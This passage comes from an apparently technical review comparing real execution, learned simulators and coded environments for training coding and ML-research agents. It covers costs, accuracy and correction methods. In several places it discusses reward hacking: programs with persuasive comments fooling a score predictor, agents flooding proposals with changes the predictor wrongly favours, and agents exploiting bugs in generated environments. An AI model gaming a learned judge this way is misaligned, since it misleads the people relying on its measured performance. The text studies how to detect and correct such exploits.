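| Both, corrected (WMRL) | 286 / 349 | 16.4 / 21.6 | 28.8 / 32.8 |

WMRL needed about a third of the computing time of real training, and its agents scored higher in all four comparisons. When real runs were mixed in without the corrections, the agents scored lower than those trained on real runs only. Adding only the curve to the uncorrected mixture raised scores by 2.2 to 2.8 points, while adding only the weights raised them by 0.9 to 1.7.

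Yang and colleagues prove that bias limits the score of an agent trained only on predictions, no matter how long it trains, and that their curve raises this limit. But the proof gives no reason to expect better results than training on real scores, because eight groups with real scores contain less noise than one real group and seven predicted ones. The lead of 1.2 to 3.1 points may be partly due to luck in the training runs.

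The proof also assumes that the bias depends only on the real score, so that two equally bad programs get the same predicted score on average. Exploits break this assumption, because a useless program with persuasive comments may get a higher prediction than an equally useless one without them. Applying a non-decreasing curve to the predictions can reduce this advantage to zero, but it can't rank the persuasive program below an honest one with a lower prediction but a higher real score.

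### Showing the predictor what happened

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction that can identify an individual bad idea. In its system, LM2LM, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen agent proposes changes to the recipe for training a small language model, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The gain $g$ is the reduction in the small model's prediction error compared with the standard recipe. Measuring $g$ requires training the small model from scratch, which takes 45 GPU-hours per experiment. A typical reinforcement-learning run needs 25,600 experiments, which would cost over $16 million.

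OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicts the gains instead. The design follows *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which studies how knowledge of past experiments improves such predictions. GPT-6 Sol gets no training for the job. Its prompt contains the proposal and a list $M$ of real experiments, each with its task $e$, proposed change $a$ and measured gain. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run 100 experiments and put the results in the list $M_0$.
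2. Train the agent by reinforcement learning on the predicted gains, with penalties for repeated or unworkable proposals.
3. After steps 16, 40 and 64, take the agent's current proposals with the highest predicted gains, about 33 each time, and run them for real.
4. Add the outcomes to the list, whether good or bad, and continue training with the new list:

$$M_{u+1} = M_u \cup \{(e, a, g)\}$$

By step 96, LM2LM has used 200 real experiments and about 24,600 predictions. It tests the top-rated proposals because training is about to make them more common.

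For example, on NanoChat, a family of small open models, the predictor estimated a reward of +0.7 to +1.25 for a change in the amount of text processed per update, but the real reward was about −1.46. When Lin and colleagues kept the list fixed, the share of the agent's NanoChat proposals with this change rose from 30% to 79%. In LM2LM, the first batch of real runs included seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. The predicted reward then dropped to −1.66, and the share fell to 8%. WMRL's curve couldn't have made this correction, because it treats all proposals with the same predicted score alike.

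Without new results, the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, below the 50% expected by chance. With the updated list, accuracy at step 128 was 61%. By then the two agents were proposing different things, so Lin and colleagues also used both lists to score the same set of LM2LM's proposals from step 96. Accuracy was 46% with the original list and 61% with the updated one.

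The choice of which experiments to run matters a great deal. On held-out tasks with ordinary language models, LM2LM's proposals had an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The gain was 14.8 when the 100 extra experiments came from a prepared collection and the list then stayed fixed, and 10.8 when they were a random sample of the agent's current proposals. One lucky result caused much of the drop in the random version. An unusual replacement for local attention happened to help the model it was tried on, and the predictor began to reward it. The change then appeared in 53% of the agent's proposals for held-out OLMo models, which it made worse on average. A real result in the prompt can therefore also mislead the predictor, if the predictor generalises from a single case.

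LM2LM's average gain is well above the 6.2 that GPT-6 Sol achieved as the proposer with 300 real results in its prompt, but most of the lead comes from one model family, Qwen3. Without Qwen3, LM2LM's average gain is 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, its proposals made results slightly worse on average. Nobody has trained the same agent on real experiments alone, which would cost millions, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by using predictions.

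### What a prediction costs

In Lin and colleagues' study, the 200 real experiments took 2,758 GPU-hours, or about $39,200 at their rate, which works out to $196 each. The predictions cost about $860 in total, or 3.5 cents each. A real experiment therefore cost more than 5,000 times as much as a prediction, which makes replacing most real runs an easy decision.

Software repair is different because real execution can be fast. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for small agents in ordinary containers. Communicating with the container and running a command took 0.22 seconds per step on average, and the final tests took about 16 seconds. Preparing the container was slower, taking about 90 seconds of a roughly six-minute attempt. A simulator that writes 100 tokens per second would need three seconds for a 300-token reply. Dockerless took about 180 seconds to grade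 an attempt, more than ten times as long as these tests, though on different issues and hardware. For tests this quick, predicted feedback saves the work of building and storing containers but may well make each attempt slower.

A learned simulator also needs more expensive machines than real execution does. The containers in this experiment ran on a server with 32 processor cores and a 2-terabyte disk. At two bytes per parameter, each of SWE-World's 32-billion-parameter models takes up 64 GB of GPU memory, and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model takes up nearly 800 GB. One copy can serve many agents at once, which lowers the cost of each reply, but it occupies GPUs that could otherwise be used to train the agent.

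There seems to be no published comparison of the time and compute that the same attempt at a software task takes in a simulator and in a container. The nearest figure for language agents comes from Chen and colleagues, who report that DreamGym cut training effort, counting both sampling time and GPU hours, to between a third and a fifth of that in the real environment. That ratio covers whole training runs on WebArena, whose websites are slow and hard to reset, and the simulator had only 8 billion parameters. The Qwen Team's simulator is about 50 times that size, and the team's stated reason for building it is control rather than efficiency.

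### Real execution without containers

SWE-MiniSandbox reduces container overhead by giving each attempt a private directory instead of a container and using the Linux command `chroot` to hide everything outside it. The project's libraries go into a Python virtual environment of about 100 MB, which the system stores as a compressed archive and unpacks when an attempt begins. Many attempts can share one Python installation, while every container image includes its own copy.

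For the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-MiniSandbox reduces storage from 605 GB to 89 GB and preparation time from 90 seconds to about 24. Reinforcement learning improved three agents with 3 to 7 billion parameters by 3.4 to 4.8 percentage points in SWE-MiniSandbox, and by 3.0 to 4.6 in containers.

SWE-MiniSandbox and the container also give nearly the same verdicts. When Yuan and colleagues graded a 32-billion-parameter agent's patches in both, the results differed on 11 of the 500 issues, or 2.2%. In all 11 cases SWE-MiniSandbox passed a patch that the container failed, and each had a known cause, such as tests that would not run properly outside a container. By comparison, SWE-World's 32-billion-parameter reward model gets 24.6% of its verdicts wrong.

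With 256 attempts running at once on one machine, an attempt took 551 seconds in this system, compared with 431 in containers. The system's isolation is too weak for malicious code, and it works only on Linux. More importantly for the choice between real and simulated feedback, the project still has to install. For training, Yuan and colleagues used SWE-smith, a collection of 50,000 tasks with artificial bugs, and kept only the roughly 20,000 that worked with the default installation commands. Some of the others would need only a little more setup. But the sandbox does not help with repositories that nobody can build, and SWE-World has the most to offer there.

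### Environments written as code

A language model can also write the environment once, as a program, instead of imitating it at every step. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 environments this way in *Agent World Model*. Given a short description of, say, an online shop, GPT-5 writes ten tasks, a database to support them, sample records, the functions the agent can call, and code for checking the result. The system runs the generated code and returns any errors to GPT-5, which gets up to five tries to fix them. The average environment has 35 functions and almost 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 environments costs about $57.

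Wang and colleagues argue that state stored in a database is more reliable than simulated state. If the agent changes a delivery address, the database stores the new one, and every later call reads the same record. A simulator has to find the address again in the transcript, and it needs a model call for every reply.

One study trained Qwen3 agents of three sizes in 526 coded environments. It trained other copies on the same tasks and functions, but with GPT-5 simulating the functions' replies. The agents trained in the coded environments scored higher in all nine comparisons across three outside benchmarks. For example, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 65.9 on the function-calling test BFCLv3 after training in the coded environments and 52.5 after training with the simulator. On τ²-Bench, the scores were 33.5 and 31.3. In four of the nine comparisons, the agent trained with the simulator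 scored lower than the untrained model.

The database improves the verdict as well as making the replies consistent, because a program compares the records before and after the attempt and passes the differences to the judge, GPT-5. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the coded environments but gave the judge only the transcript. The resulting agents scored higher than the simulator's agents in four cases, lower in four and the same in one. A simulated shop has no database to inspect, so its judge presumably also had only the transcript. If so, most of the coded environments' advantage came from showing the judge what the agent had actually changed, and consistent replies alone contributed little.

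Generated code has its own errors. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments and found bugs in 74%, and 14% of the tasks were blocked. During training, about 4% of attempts ran into an environment error. A bug in code tends to produce the same wrong reply every time, which makes it easier to find and repair than a simulator's occasional errors, but also easier for an agent to exploit. The method suits applications that store and change records. Wang and colleagues left out news sites and others where the content itself matters, because someone would have to write that content first.

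### Choosing for a given task

If a project installs and its tests finish in seconds, there is little reason to simulate them, because running them is faster and more accurate than predicting their results with a large model. Where the original service is unavailable but its rules are simple enough to program, as with bookings or orders, a coded environment is the better substitute. Learned simulators make most sense for repositories that won't build, web content, irreversible actions, and experiments that take hours. They suit long experiments best, because developers can still do some real runs to correct the predictions. If no real run is possible, developers can't tell whether the training worked.

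The price of a false pass determines how many predictions to check. Suppose a real test costs $c$, accepting a bad patch costs $L$, and a share $q$ of predicted passes are correct. If the test would catch every bad patch, running it after a predicted pass is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)\,L > c$$

With SWE-World's $q$ of 0.779, this holds when a bad patch costs more than about 4.5 times as much as a test. For a weak agent with a $q$ of 0.24, the threshold is 1.3 times. One bad example among thousands in a fine-tuning set may cost less than that, but a bad patch in a product that people use nearly always costs more. In reinforcement learning, a false pass does much more harm when the agent learns to repeat it.

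Predictions are also less reliable when the task differs more from the simulator's records. *MLE-World* (2026), another predictor of machine-learning experiments, keeps failed runs in its training data for this reason. A model that has seen only clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs, where a search for better programs most needs accurate predictions. A new library or a much weaker agent creates the same problem, and developers should use their first real runs on these cases. They can then track the simulator's error on recent real runs, as WMRL does, and run more attempts for real when the error grows. WMRL only gives its real runs more weight, up to the cap, and keeps their share at about a tenth.
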